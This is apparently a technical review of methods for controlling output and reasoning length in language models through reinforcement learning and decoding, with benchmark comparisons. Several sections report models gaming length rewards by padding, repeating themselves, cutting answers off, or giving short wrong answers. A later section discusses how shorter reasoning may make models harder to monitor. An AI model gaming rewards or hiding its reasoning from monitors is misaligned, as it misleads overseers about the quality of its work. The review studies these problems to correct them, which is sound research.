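| Reward | Exactly (words off) | About (%) | Upper bound (%) | Lower bound (%) | Range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.2 | 9.5 | 99.0 | 28.5 | 33.0 |
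| Binary | 25.5 | 23.5 | 95.5 | 73.0 | 56.5 |
| Plateau | 6.1 | 77.0 | 96.5 | 88.0 | 83.0 |
| Linear proximity | 6.7 | 82.5 | 56.5 | 89.0 | 65.0 |
| Exponential proximity | 5.6 | 79.5 | 61.5 | 96.0 | 64.5 |

The binary reward helped little with exact targets because the untrained model hit them only 0.5% of the time. At that rate, about 98% of groups of four outputs contain no success, so every output in those groups gets a reward of 0. A reward based on distance from the target can still rank the four misses.

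Both proximity rewards caused far more violations of upper bounds. Fujikoshi and Okadome attribute this to the risk of writing close to the limit, but their formula also gives some violations a higher reward than some valid answers. With a limit of 100 words, a 50-word summary gets e^(−0.2), about 0.82, while a 105-word summary gets e^(−0.05), about 0.95. For a hard limit, every output over the limit should get a lower reward than any valid one.

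Compliance with ranges also fell, even though the plateau and linear proximity rewards are identical for ranges. Training on the other instructions may have caused this drop, or it may be due to chance, since the researchers trained each model only once. The second model, Gemma-3-1b-it, satisfied slightly more instructions overall with the exponential reward than with the plateau reward, so the best reward may depend on the model.

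### Adding a counting exercise

*LARFT* (Length-Aware Reinforcement Fine-Tuning) adds a second task to GRPO. After the model writes its four outputs, a program puts each one into a new prompt asking for its word count. The model then trains on the correct count with an ordinary supervised loss. Even an output that misses the requested length, such as a 260-word answer to a 200-word request, provides a correct training example for this counting task.

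The total loss is the GRPO loss plus λ times the counting loss. At step t of T, the weight is:

λ = 0.005 · [1 + cos(πt / T)]

The weight falls from 0.01 at the start of training to 0.005 halfway through and 0 at the end, so the model is trained to count mainly in the early stages.

The researchers started with about 1.5 million prompts and answers in English and Chinese. They removed mathematics, code, exam questions and other tasks poorly suited to an arbitrary length. They then used GPT-4.1 to help select suitable prompts, and a language model to rewrite each one to ask for exactly the length of its existing answer. Of the 8,732 examples that remained, 64% had targets of 500 words or fewer. Every example set an exact target, so the training included no bounds or ranges.

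An ablation, which changes one part of a method at a time, tested the counting weight on Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the Length Score on LIFEBench for targets under 4,000 words and the average error on Wang and colleagues' benchmark of shorter texts.

| Counting weight | Length Score | Error on shorter texts (words) |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO only) | 70.9 | 9.0 |
| Starts at 0.005 and declines | 75.7 | 8.5 |
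| Starts at 0.01 and declines | 80.6 | 7.0 |
| Starts at 0.05 and declines | 79.3 | 7.4 |
| No decline | 73.4 | 8.8 |

Lowering the counting task's weight during training mattered more than the exact starting weight. With a constant weight, the task added only 2.5 points to the Length Score, possibly because it kept pulling the model towards counting late in training, when the model should have been refining its answers.

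Models trained only on counting scored about the same as before, with Llama-3.2-3B going from 40.9 to 40.7 and Qwen2.5-3B from 46.0 to 46.8. After GRPO, these models scored 3.9 points higher on average than models trained with GRPO alone. *LARFT*, which trains counting and length control together, scored another 3.0 points higher. Learning to count therefore seems to help only when the model is also trained to produce the requested length.

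The size of the benefit is uncertain, because those two gains add up to 6.9 points but the main results put *LARFT* 9.5 points above GRPO alone on the same benchmark. The counting task may also help for a reason unrelated to counting. With GRPO alone, the model's token choices quickly became less varied and its reward levelled off, while with *LARFT* they stayed more varied and the model continued to improve. A comparison with an unrelated extra task would show whether counting itself matters.

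### Length in the hidden states

The researchers also probed Qwen2.5-7B for length information before and after training. For 100 prompts with targets of 128 to 512 words, they tried to predict the length of each finished answer from the hidden states at its first and last tokens.

The model trained with *LARFT* gave the most accurate length predictions at both the first and last tokens. At the first token, the early layers held almost no information about the final length, but predictions improved sharply around layer 10 of 28. At the last token, predictions were accurate by layer 2. The researchers interpret the first-token result as better planning and the last-token result as better awareness of length.

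Both results could have simpler explanations. The prompt states the target, so a probe can predict the length by recovering the requested number, and this prediction is more accurate for models that follow the request more closely. At the last token, the hidden states already contain information about position, which reveals the length. A stronger test would change the length information and check whether the answer's length also changed, as Gurnee and colleagues did for line breaks.

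### Reaching the length without a good answer

If a prompt requests 200 words and the reward depends only on length, any 200-word output earns the maximum reward. The model can pad its answer or repeat itself to reach the target, or stop mid-sentence to avoid exceeding it. This is an example of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the designer wanted.

*Chart-RVR* (2025) rewarded models for reasoning at greater length about charts, and some padded their output with line breaks. This could ruin a training run, because models that learned the trick never recovered. The paper gave half the reward at 100 tokens and the full reward only at a higher threshold, so the model could lengthen its answers gradually. It also gave no reward to outputs with more than five line breaks in a row.

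Repetition is a more common way to game a length reward. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a model lengthened its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. A penalty for repeated word sequences reduced this, and it worked best when applied to the repeated tokens rather than to the whole output. Length rewards don't always increase repetition. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) tracked the longest repeated passage in each output and found that repetition fell after the first 15 training steps.

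*LARFT* discards highly repetitive outputs before it calculates advantages. This stops them from earning a reward but, unlike a penalty, doesn't make them less likely.

Filters for exact repetition miss paraphrases. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) warn in *LongWriter-Zero* that a model can easily reach a long target by writing nearly identical paragraphs, so they penalise overlap in meaning as well as in wording.

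Abrupt endings are harder to rule out. A program can reject an answer with no final punctuation, but it can't easily tell whether the conclusion is missing. Jie, Meng and colleagues (2024) read a sample of summaries for *Prompt-Based Length Controlled Generation with Multiple Control Types*, a later version of their study, and found no meaningless repetition or sudden cut-offs. Their precautions included adding a supervised loss on reference summaries and stopping training if similarity to the references fell by more than one point.

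A model trained to meet a length limit can still write fluent text that is false. Fujikoshi and Okadome asked their trained model to summarise a news story about a fatal rafting accident within 60 words. It stayed within the limit but invented the victim's age and wrote that her family was appealing against the verdict, when the article said that the convicted men could appeal. They believe that training on length alone made such errors more common, but they didn't count them. The average quality score from one AI judge fell only from 17.8 to 17.2 out of 20, so a small drop in the average doesn't rule out serious mistakes.

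### Rewarding quality as well

Adding a quality score to the reward reduces what the model gains from these tricks. Wu and colleagues used three rewards, for length, writing quality and format, to train a 32-billion-parameter model to write long texts. The format reward also penalizes repetition. For a 3,000-word essay, the length reward is at its maximum between 2,700 and 3,300 words and falls steadily outside that range.

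They normalise each reward within the group before averaging the three advantages, because a reward with a larger numerical range could otherwise dominate the others. The final model did well on long-form writing tests, but no run left out one of the rewards, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

With averaging, a very good length score can still make up for poor writing. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) uses a quality threshold instead. If an output satisfies the checkable requirements, its reward rises by 1 when a reward model rates its quality above the threshold and falls by 0.5 when it doesn't. The threshold for each prompt is the average rating of eight answers from a much larger model, so it is lower for hard prompts.

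*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) proposes adjusting the reward according to how likely the answer would be as a response to the request without its constraints. This should penalize answers that meet the word count but ignore the question.

Quality rewards bring back the bias towards long answers. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a model trained with a conventional reward model wrote creative texts 45% longer than those of a model trained with a different kind of quality judge, and added seven times as much unnecessary explanation or praise of its own work.

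A length reward can counter this bias, but it sometimes greatly reduces measured quality. *How2Everything* (2026) trained models to write step-by-step instructions. Without a length reward, Qwen3-8B's instructions were 53% longer than the references and scored 67.0 on the paper's quality benchmark. With a length reward, they matched the references' average length but scored 48.6. The longer versions may have included steps that the shorter ones left out, or the judge may have favored longer text. Comparing answers of equal length would help to separate these two effects.

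## Length penalties for reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, often using thousands of tokens. Users want the right answer for as few tokens as possible, because every token costs money and takes time, but they rarely ask for the working to have a particular length. The working is often much longer than it needs to be. Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, mention that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B wrote over 10,000 tokens to answer "What is 2 + 3?"

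*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares several ways of controlling length and finds that accuracy often rises with reasoning length up to a peak, then levels off or falls. A model that reasons past its peak can therefore write less without losing accuracy, but shortening its reasoning below the peak makes it less accurate.

Developers usually shorten a model's reasoning through reinforcement learning, adding a length penalty to the reward for correct answers. A program has to check the answers, so most experiments use maths problems. Developers who use closed models can't add such a penalty and have to rely on effort settings.

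### Why a fixed penalty can make a model give up

The simplest reward charges a fixed price α for every token:

reward = (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) − α · length

Suppose the penalty per token, α, is 0.0001. If the model solves an easy problem in 1,000 tokens, it earns a reward of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. On a hard problem, it might succeed 30% of the time if it writes 8,000 tokens, for an average reward of 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. A wrong guess after 50 tokens earns −0.005, so training favours the guess.

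A smaller α doesn't fully solve this problem, because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group. For example, if a group consists of four wrong answers of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, their rewards differ only in the length penalty, so the division cancels α. The shortest answer gets an advantage of 1.34 whether α is 0.0001 or a thousand times smaller. Whenever all attempts at a problem fail, GRPO therefore trains the model to give shorter wrong answers.

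### Comparing outputs for the same problem

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its model Kimi k1.5 with a penalty that depends on the other outputs for the same problem. A program finds the shortest and longest outputs in the group and calculates this for each one:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A correct answer gets λ as its length reward, whether positive or negative. A wrong answer gets λ only if it is negative, and otherwise 0. The developer multiplies the length reward by a weight and adds it to the reward for correctness. With a weight of 1, four outputs might score as follows:

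| Output | λ | Length reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens, wrong | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4,000 tokens, correct | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 8,000 tokens, wrong | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 10,000 tokens, correct | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The penalty adapts to the problem, because a long answer loses reward only if other attempts at the same problem were shorter. But long wrong answers also score below short wrong ones, so a model that fails every attempt learns to stop sooner. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) warns that rewarding shorter wrong answers could encourage reward hacking, and argues for a variant that rewards brevity only in correct answers.

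*Kevin* (2025) used Kimi's length penalty to train a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model to write programs for graphics processors. After ten training steps, the model no longer wrote any reasoning, and its reward collapsed. This was a single attempt, so a smaller weight or a later start for the penalty might have worked.

### A budget in the prompt

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user choose the length. They added "Think for N tokens" to each training problem, with N picked at random between 100 and 4,000, and used this reward:

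reward = (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) − 0.0003 · |N − length|

If the target length N is 1,000 tokens, a correct answer of 1,500 tokens gets a reward of 0.85, and a wrong answer of exactly 1,000 tokens gets 0. A correct answer scores lower than that wrong answer only if it misses the target by more than 3,333 tokens.

This reward produces a model called L1-Exact. Further training turns it into L1-Max, which treats N as an upper bound. Its reward for a correct answer is 0.5 + α · (N − length), kept between 0 and 1. If α is again 0.0003 and N is 1,000, a correct answer earns 0.62 at 600 tokens and 0.35 at 1,500. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length, so the model gains nothing by giving up early.

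Aggarwal and Welleck trained L1 from DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model, using 40,000 maths problems for 700 steps, with another 120 steps for L1-Max. They compared L1 with budget forcing, in which a program cuts the reasoning off at the limit or inserts "Wait" to prolong it. At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1's accuracy was 20 to 25 percentage points higher.

One of their examples shows how a tight budget can lead to errors. With 512 tokens, the model chose the right method for a problem about complex numbers but added 104,976 and 186,624 to get 391,600, which is 100,000 too high, and answered 625.6. With 3,600 tokens, it reached the correct answer, 540. Words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent in 4,096-token outputs as in 512-token ones.

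L1-Max was as accurate overall as a version of DeepScaleR-1.5B trained with the same 4,000-token window but no length targets, and L1-Exact was about one point worse. The original DeepScaleR-1.5B, trained with a 24,000-token window, solved 27.3% of the problems in the 2025 AIME, a hard American school competition, while L1-Exact solved 22.5% and L1-Max 21.5%.

L1 follows individual length requests, but its headline error of 3% understates how far individual outputs miss the target. That figure compares the average length with the target, so outputs that are too long offset those that are too short. The root-mean-square error avoids this by squaring each miss before averaging. The table shows both errors for L1-Exact, before and after 500 more training steps.

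| Task | Error of the average (%) | Root-mean-square error (%) | Error of the average, more training (%) | Root-mean-square error, more training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 3.0 | 18.4 | 3.2 | 10.0 |
| General reasoning | 21.2 | 31.4 | 10.9 | 16.8 |
| General knowledge | 40.5 | 42.6 | 23.6 | 33.5 |

The extra training made the model slightly less accurate at large budgets, perhaps because it could no longer exceed the target on hard problems. The target covers the whole output, so L1 can't control the lengths of the reasoning and the visible answer separately.

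Commercial developers have adopted the method. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training the model for about 300 steps with the L1-Exact reward and 100 with the L1-Max reward. The developers used five budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, instead of random ones, to speed up learning.

### Lighter penalties for harder problems

Xiang and colleagues' Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP) needs no budget from the user. The model tries each training problem K times, and the share of correct answers, p, determines the price of each token:

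reward = (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) − β · length · max(p, 1/K)

The penalty per token therefore rises with the model's solve rate on a problem. With 16 attempts, it is eight times as high when all 16 answers are correct as when two are. According to the paper's abstract, the penalty scales inversely with the solve rate, but in the formula and the rest of the explanation it rises with the solve rate.

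Xiang and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B this way for 100 steps. On MATH-500, average length fell from 2,326 tokens to 646 and accuracy from 81% to 80%. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, length fell from 3,906 tokens to 2,254, while accuracy rose from 22% to 24%. The trained model used 5.35 times as many tokens on the hardest 30% of problems as on the easiest 30%, compared with 2.41 times before training.

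The AIME result makes the penalty look better than it is, because a cap of 4,096 tokens applied to every output. The original model's outputs averaged 3,906 tokens, so the cap cut off most of its answers. When Aggarwal and Welleck allowed the same model about 8,000 tokens, it solved 40.2% of the 2024 problems and 27.3% of the 2025 ones. ALP preserved accuracy under a tight cap, which is a weaker result than preserving the model's full ability.

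The formula may also protect hard problems less than it seems to. With the β used in the main experiments, 0.0000001, the penalty for a 4,000-token answer to an easy problem is only 0.0004. A penalty that small hardly matters in a group with both right and wrong answers, but it does matter when all the answers are right or all are wrong, because GRPO then magnifies the small differences between penalties and cancels both β and p. If Xiang and colleagues used the standard version of GRPO, training on problems that the model never solves pushed it towards shorter answers as strongly as training on problems that it always solves.

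*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) penalizes an output only when it is close to the maximum length. The penalty for correct answers shrinks as the problem gets harder, while wrong answers in that range always receive the full penalty. Shortening a wrong answer that already avoids the penalty doesn't increase its reward, so the model has no incentive to stop after a few lines.

### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

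A developer may care about the total bill, not the length of any one answer. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, set a budget B for the average output and let the training program find the right penalty weight. The reward for each output is:

reward = (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) − λ · max(0, (length − B) / B)

After each training step, the program updates the weight:

λ ← λ + η · (average length / B − 1)

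If B is 2,000 and λ is 0.2, a correct answer earns 1 at 1,000 tokens and 0.9 at 3,000. If the outputs in a training step average 3,000 tokens and η is 0.01, λ rises to 0.205. λ falls whenever the average is below budget and can reach 0, which leaves only the reward for correctness. An upper limit on λ ensures that a correct answer over budget still earns more than a wrong one within it.

Outputs within budget get no bonus for being shorter, and this proved essential. When the researchers let the penalty become a bonus below the budget (2,000 tokens, for example), the model's outputs shrank to almost nothing early in training. The model partly recovered but ended up less accurate and more verbose than the version without the bonus, with 47.4% correct at 3,281 tokens compared with 48.3% at 2,119.

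They trained DeepScaleR-1.5B for 300 steps and the DeepSeek model it came from for 500, both on the 40,000 maths problems that L1 used. The table shows averages over four maths benchmarks. Outputs could run to 32,000 tokens on the benchmarks but were capped at 4,000 during training. ThinkPrune lowers the training cap in stages.

| Starting model | Training | Average tokens | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
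| DeepScaleR-1.5B | None | 5,176 | 51.1 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | GRPO, no penalty | 3,484 | 48.4 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | L1-Max | 2,231 | 45.4 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | ThinkPrune | 2,819 | 49.7 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | LACONIC, B = 2,000 | 2,462 | 50.3 |
| DeepSeek-1.5B | None | 9,940 | 46.7 |
| DeepSeek-1.5B | GRPO, no penalty | 4,892 | 44.5 |
| DeepSeek-1.5B | LACONIC, B = 1,500 | 2,914 | 44.6 |

LACONIC cut tokens by 52% and 71% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 2.1 points. Much of the reduction in tokens came from the 4,000-token cap, since GRPO without a penalty already cut tokens by 33% and 51%. With the penalty, the models used 29% and 40% fewer tokens than with GRPO alone and were no less accurate.

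The averages hide a larger loss on hard problems. On AIME 2024, DeepScaleR-1.5B fell from 38.8% to 34.8% and DeepSeek-1.5B from 30.0% to 24.2%.

An average budget also doesn't limit any single output. With B at 2,000, the trained model averaged 1,556 tokens on MATH and 3,976 on AIME, and individual answers vary more than those averages. An average budget is a sensible way to control a monthly bill, because hard problems get more tokens. It doesn't help someone who needs every answer within 2,000 tokens, or who wants 500 tokens for one request and 3,000 for the next. L1 adjusts to the length requested each time, though at the expense of accuracy in these tests.

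*LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same penalty and update rule, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. It keeps the final reward between −1 and 1 to prevent extreme values. This limit is also useful because a wrong answer already has the lowest possible reward, so the penalty can't lower it further and the model gains nothing by making the answer shorter.

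Li and colleagues compared the self-adjusting weight with a constant one on four sets of competition problems.

| Model and target | Weight | Change in tokens (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-1.5B, 4,000 | Constant | −57.8 | −1.6 |
| DeepSeek-1.5B, 4,000 | Self-adjusting | −62.7 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 12,000 | Constant | −18.4 | −2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 12,000 | Self-adjusting | −26.2 | −1.0 |
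| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 8,000 | Constant | −38.3 | −5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 8,000 | Self-adjusting | −38.4 | −5.5 |

Adjusting the weight helped Qwen3-4B-Thinking with the looser target but made almost no difference with the tighter one. The stronger model's output also could not be shortened as much without losing accuracy. At the 8,000-token target, it lost 2.7 points on the easiest of the four sets and 6.9 on the hardest. The 60% reduction claimed in the abstract applies only to the smaller model.

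*Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) adjusts the length penalty's weight based on accuracy instead of length. The penalty grows while the model answers at least as well as it did before training, and shrinks when accuracy drops. This protects accuracy more directly, but the developer can't set a length budget.

### Cutting off long outputs

The crudest penalty is truncation, in which the program stops every output at a limit and gives unfinished ones a reward of 0. Earlier attempts often made models less accurate. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, argue that the fault lay in the rest of the training recipe. (They are a different group from the one behind LACONIC.) With a limit of 4,000 tokens, they found three problems and changed the recipe to deal with each:

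- Truncation makes rewards within a group noisier, so GRPO's standard deviation becomes unreliable. They divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead, which raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 3 points at the same length.
- Clipping mostly affected unlikely words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which start new lines of reasoning. They let training raise a token's probability further before clipping applied.
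- Early in training, all 16 outputs earned 0 on about half of the problems. Later, all 16 were correct on nearly 40%. They discarded both kinds of problem and drew new ones.

Without the last change, the model's outputs settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the allowed length. With it, outputs first became much shorter, then grew again as the model learned to use the allowed length on harder problems.

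The next table shows average length over five maths benchmarks and accuracy on AIME 2024. Nemotron-8B had a limit of 6,000 tokens.

| Model | Tokens before | Tokens after | AIME before (%) | AIME after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 10,499 | 2,466 | 29.8 | 34.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 7,747 | 2,405 | 55.4 | 55.6 |
| Nemotron-8B | 5,996 | 2,735 | 66.4 | 63.5 |

These are the best results of any method here, but the smallest model's accuracy gain may have little to do with shorter output. The model was also trained on 40,000 extra problems, and training it with the new recipe but no length limit would show how much those problems contributed. Nemotron-8B, the strongest of the three models, lost accuracy, which Liu and colleagues attribute to public training data that was too easy for it. They recovered the loss by adding only the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaled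 down, to the original model. That version solved 66.7% of the AIME problems and averaged 3,237 tokens.

Wrong answers shrank the most, as in Su and colleagues' experiments with preference pairs. On AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B's wrong answers went from 736 reasoning steps to 131, and its correct ones from 245 to 108.

Liu and colleagues then used their recipe with other penalties, including L1-Max's. Changing the penalty traded some accuracy for shorter answers, or the reverse, but no penalty was clearly better than truncation on both accuracy and length. Truncation also reduces the compute needed for training, because the model never generates the rest of a long output.

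The limit still has to suit the task. The *Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026), on a model for controlling robots, compares training limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The 4,000-token limit substantially reduced performance on complex reasoning, while the 16,000-token limit gave better results with only moderately longer outputs. The developers didn't go higher because their separate reward for saving tokens would have had little effect at a higher limit.

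### What readers lose when reasoning gets shorter

People and monitoring programs read a model's reasoning to find mistakes and misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test. Shorter reasoning could make this easier. For example, the addition error in L1's 512-token solution is easy to spot. But shorter reasoning could also leave out steps that a reader needs.

Xiang and colleagues counted certain phrases before and after training with ALP. Average length fell by 51% and repeated phrases by 53%, so the reasoning was about as repetitive for its length as before. Phrases such as "verify" and "double-check" fell by 66%, and signs of backtracking such as "wait" fell by 62%. Relative to the length of its reasoning, the model therefore either checked its work less often or just wrote down fewer of its checks, and counting phrases can't distinguish between the two.

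*Monitoring Monitorability* finds that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor. This is a correlation across models and amounts of reasoning, so it doesn't show that a length penalty makes a given model harder to monitor.

Bakker and Anwar (2026) come closest to a direct test in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They worked with three models whose reasoning had become less useful to a monitor, each for a different reason, and in one of them the cause was compression of the reasoning. They then trained the models with a reward for reasoning that carries more information about the model's output. Monitoring improved for all three, which suggests that a developer could shorten reasoning and then repair at least some of the damage.

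OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures models' ability to solve problems without visible reasoning and their related ability to control what their visible reasoning contains. Models that were better at predicting text before reinforcement learning were also better at solving problems without visible reasoning, and some changes in architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase models' control over their visible reasoning. OpenAI describes both abilities as imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, and neither measures the effect of a length penalty.

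A length penalty could still plausibly make reasoning harder for people to follow, because it rewards a model for leaving out any step it can do without writing it down. Better models can do more steps this way. To measure this effect, researchers could train the same model with and without a penalty, then compare how well people can predict each version's answers and find its errors from the reasoning alone.

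## Comparing the methods on the same model

Scores from different papers can't be used to rank the methods, because results vary so much with the model, task and unit of length. A few experiments avoid part of this problem by applying several methods to one model.

### Training methods

*LARFT* compares six kinds of training on four open models, using the same examples. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The short texts are mostly under 500 words, and the long ones start at about 500.

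| Training | LIFEBench Length Score | Error on short texts (words) | Score on long texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8 | 24.0 | 78.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 30.1 | 47.8 | 82.0 |
| PositionID | 31.6 | 53.0 | 83.1 |
| Ruler | 31.8 | 65.4 | 83.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 65.2 | 9.7 | 79.5 |
| GRPO | 70.9 | 9.0 | 93.8 |
| LARFT | 80.6 | 7.0 | 96.8 |

On all four models, the three purely supervised methods lowered the LIFEBench score, GRPO raised it, and LARFT raised it most. Supervised fine-tuning before GRPO helped only Llama-3.2-3B.

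The long-text scores look different partly because their formula is more lenient. An answer that is 20% too short scores 87.5 on the long texts but only 37 on LIFEBench. The supervised methods improved the long-text score in 11 of 12 cases but made short texts much less accurate in length, as would happen if the models had simply learned to write more.

The experiment doesn't isolate the difference between imitation and rewards. The answers used for supervised fine-tuning came from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, so the small models learned its style along with its answer lengths. GRPO trained the small models on their own answers.

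The researchers also ran every competing method themselves. LARFT beat GRPO by 5.8 to 12.3 points, and this lead is fairly convincing because it appears on all four models and both methods share the same settings. The low scores for Ruler and PositionID are weaker evidence because their original setups were very different.

### Side effects on other abilities

Length training can damage abilities unrelated to length. In these experiments, it damaged Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the most. The table shows that model's scores on multiple-choice questions about many subjects (MMLU), grade-school maths (GSM8K), following checkable instructions (IFEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

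| Training | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 82.5 | 85.9 | 31.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 67.7 | 84.0 | 76.3 | 32.8 |
| PositionID | 40.4 | 81.1 | 63.2 | 25.5 |
| Ruler | 37.2 | 79.1 | 48.6 | 24.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 65.1 | 77.5 | 64.8 | 28.4 |
| GRPO | 66.9 | 74.2 | 73.4 | 32.1 |
| LARFT | 67.3 | 74.5 | 81.4 | 31.3 |

*LARFT* reports in its table that Llama-3.1-8B fell by 8 points on GSM8K, but its text gives the largest drop on MMLU, GSM8K and GPQA as 2.02 points, for Qwen2.5-3B on GPQA. The 8-point drop is about 105 of GSM8K's 1,319 problems, which is far too many to be chance. The drop on GPQA could easily be chance, since it amounts to about nine questions.

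GRPO alone caused almost the same loss in maths, so LARFT's counting exercise probably didn't cause it. Both methods reward only length, and the training data left out maths. But Qwen2.5-7B got slightly better at maths with either method, so the effect depends on the model. The paper correctly reports an average loss of 1.45 points across all models and tests, but nearly 60% of the total loss comes from Llama-3.1-8B.

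GRPO also cut that model's IFEval score by 12.5 points, while LARFT cut it by 4.5. Qwen2.5-3B gained a point with GRPO and lost 1.7 with LARFT, although the paper's text states that GRPO lowered this score on every model.

The MMLU scores for Ruler and PositionID are suspicious. On Llama-3.2-3B, both methods cut MMLU from 61.5% to about 24%, roughly the score expected from guessing among four options. Yet the models still solved at least two thirds of the GSM8K problems. Both methods train models to write unusual markers, so the models may have lost the ability to answer in the expected format rather than their knowledge. The Ruler paper reported only small changes on most benchmarks.

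With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, LARFT improved the writing quality of long texts on three of the four models, while GRPO alone lowered it on three.

### Controlling length without changing the model

Zhang and colleagues, who developed the length guide, compared several methods that don't change the model's weights. They also used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with exact targets of 32 to 1,024 tokens. The table shows Length Scores for different numbers of calls, and the average absolute deviation with the most calls.

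| Method | 1 call | 2 calls | 4 calls | 8 calls | Deviation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPEL | 28.8 | – | – | – | 141 |
| Plain prompt, keeping the best answer | 30.9 | 38.4 | 47.2 | 58.1 | 29 |
| Length guide | 64.8 | – | – | – | 44 |
| Counts inserted as the model writes | – | 30.4 | 46.5 | 66.6 | 16 |
| Revision | – | 60.6 | 69.0 | 71.3 | 14 |
| Revision with length guide | – | 73.8 | 80.5 | 83.6 | 6 |

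Revising a first draft once, which takes two calls, beat choosing the best of eight independent answers on both measures. Adding the length guide to each call improved the score by another 11 to 13 points. Two guided calls also beat eight unguided ones, although each guided call takes longer.

The ranking of the other methods depends on the measure. The length guide has a higher Length Score than best-of-eight but also a larger average deviation, probably because a few of its answers are very far from the target length. Someone who can discard bad answers may prefer the guide, but best-of-eight may be better if every answer has to be used.

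The model received counts less often than in the original design by Xiao and colleagues, which inserted one after every sentence. Here, each continuation used a call, so the model received at most one count in the two-call version and seven in the eight-call version, while a 1,000-token answer can have 40 sentences or more. The rise from 30.4 to 66.6 suggests that more frequent counts might have helped further.

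Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the quality of the finished answers in this test.

### Why the countdown prompt did so badly

CAPEL scored lower than the plain prompt, even though it had greatly improved exact matches in its developers' tests. Zhang and colleagues changed the request from words to tokens, kept the countdown, and counted the tokens left after a program removed the markers.

The example in CAPEL's original prompt, "Hello, world! How's everything? Great.", has five words but about ten tokens, because punctuation marks are usually separate tokens. A model that still wrote one word per marker would therefore write too much. Even a model that tried to mark every token could miss the target, because markers can split a word into pieces that form fewer tokens when the program rejoins them.

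If the model counted words instead of tokens, its answers would be only about 30% too long. CAPEL's average deviation was 141%, so some answers must have run far past the target.

The same thing may happen with words. For Qwen3-8B on MT-Bench-LI, the text of Xie and Lee's paper gives an exact-match rate of 79.8% and an average error of 1.1 words, but its tables give 40.6% and 464 words. If the text is right, the switch from words to tokens probably caused most of CAPEL's errors here. If the tables are right, a model of similar size already failed to keep the countdown under control when counting words. CAPEL's poor score here is therefore a good reason not to use it for token targets, but it is weak evidence about word targets.

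### Why the two sets of scores can't be combined

The scores for revision with a length guide (83.6) and LARFT (80.6) do not show which method is better, although both studies used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a version of LIFEBench. The untrained model with a plain prompt scored 53.8 in one study and 30.9 in the other. *LARFT* uses targets of up to about 2,000 words or Chinese characters, while Zhang and colleagues measured length in tokens and stopped at 1,024. The sampling temperature also differed, at 0.6 in the first study and 1.0 in the second.

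Comparing the gains can also mislead, because a method tested where the model starts out worse can gain more points without ending up more accurate. Reducing an excess from 70% to 20% raises the Length Score by 42 points, while reducing it from 30% to 10% raises it by 27.

A fair test would use revision to meet word targets with both the original model and the LARFT version. The trained model would probably need fewer corrections, just as PPO and best-of-eight selection worked better together in Jie and colleagues' tests.

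### A trained model against a guided one

One small experiment compares training directly with decoding control, though its aim is shorter reasoning rather than a requested length. In *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026; not the *LongWriter-Zero* group) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct with a reward for correct answers within a length limit. Zhang and colleagues compared the resulting model, ART, with the original model steered by their length guide on the 2025 AIME problems.

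| Model | Average tokens | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6,595 | 60.0 |
| Original with guide | 5,611 | 54.2 |
| Original with stronger guidance | 5,422 | 52.9 |
| ART | 5,599 | 51.3 |
| ART with weak guidance | 5,391 | 49.6 |
| ART with strong guidance | 4,949 | 46.3 |

At about 5,600 tokens, the guided original scored 2.9 points higher than ART. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the gap amounts to less than one problem. The percentages are consistent with eight attempts at each problem, which would make the difference seven answers out of 240. If each answer had roughly an even chance of being right, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.6 points. The true standard error is probably somewhat smaller, because models solve some problems every time and others never, but the gap is still too small to show which method is better.

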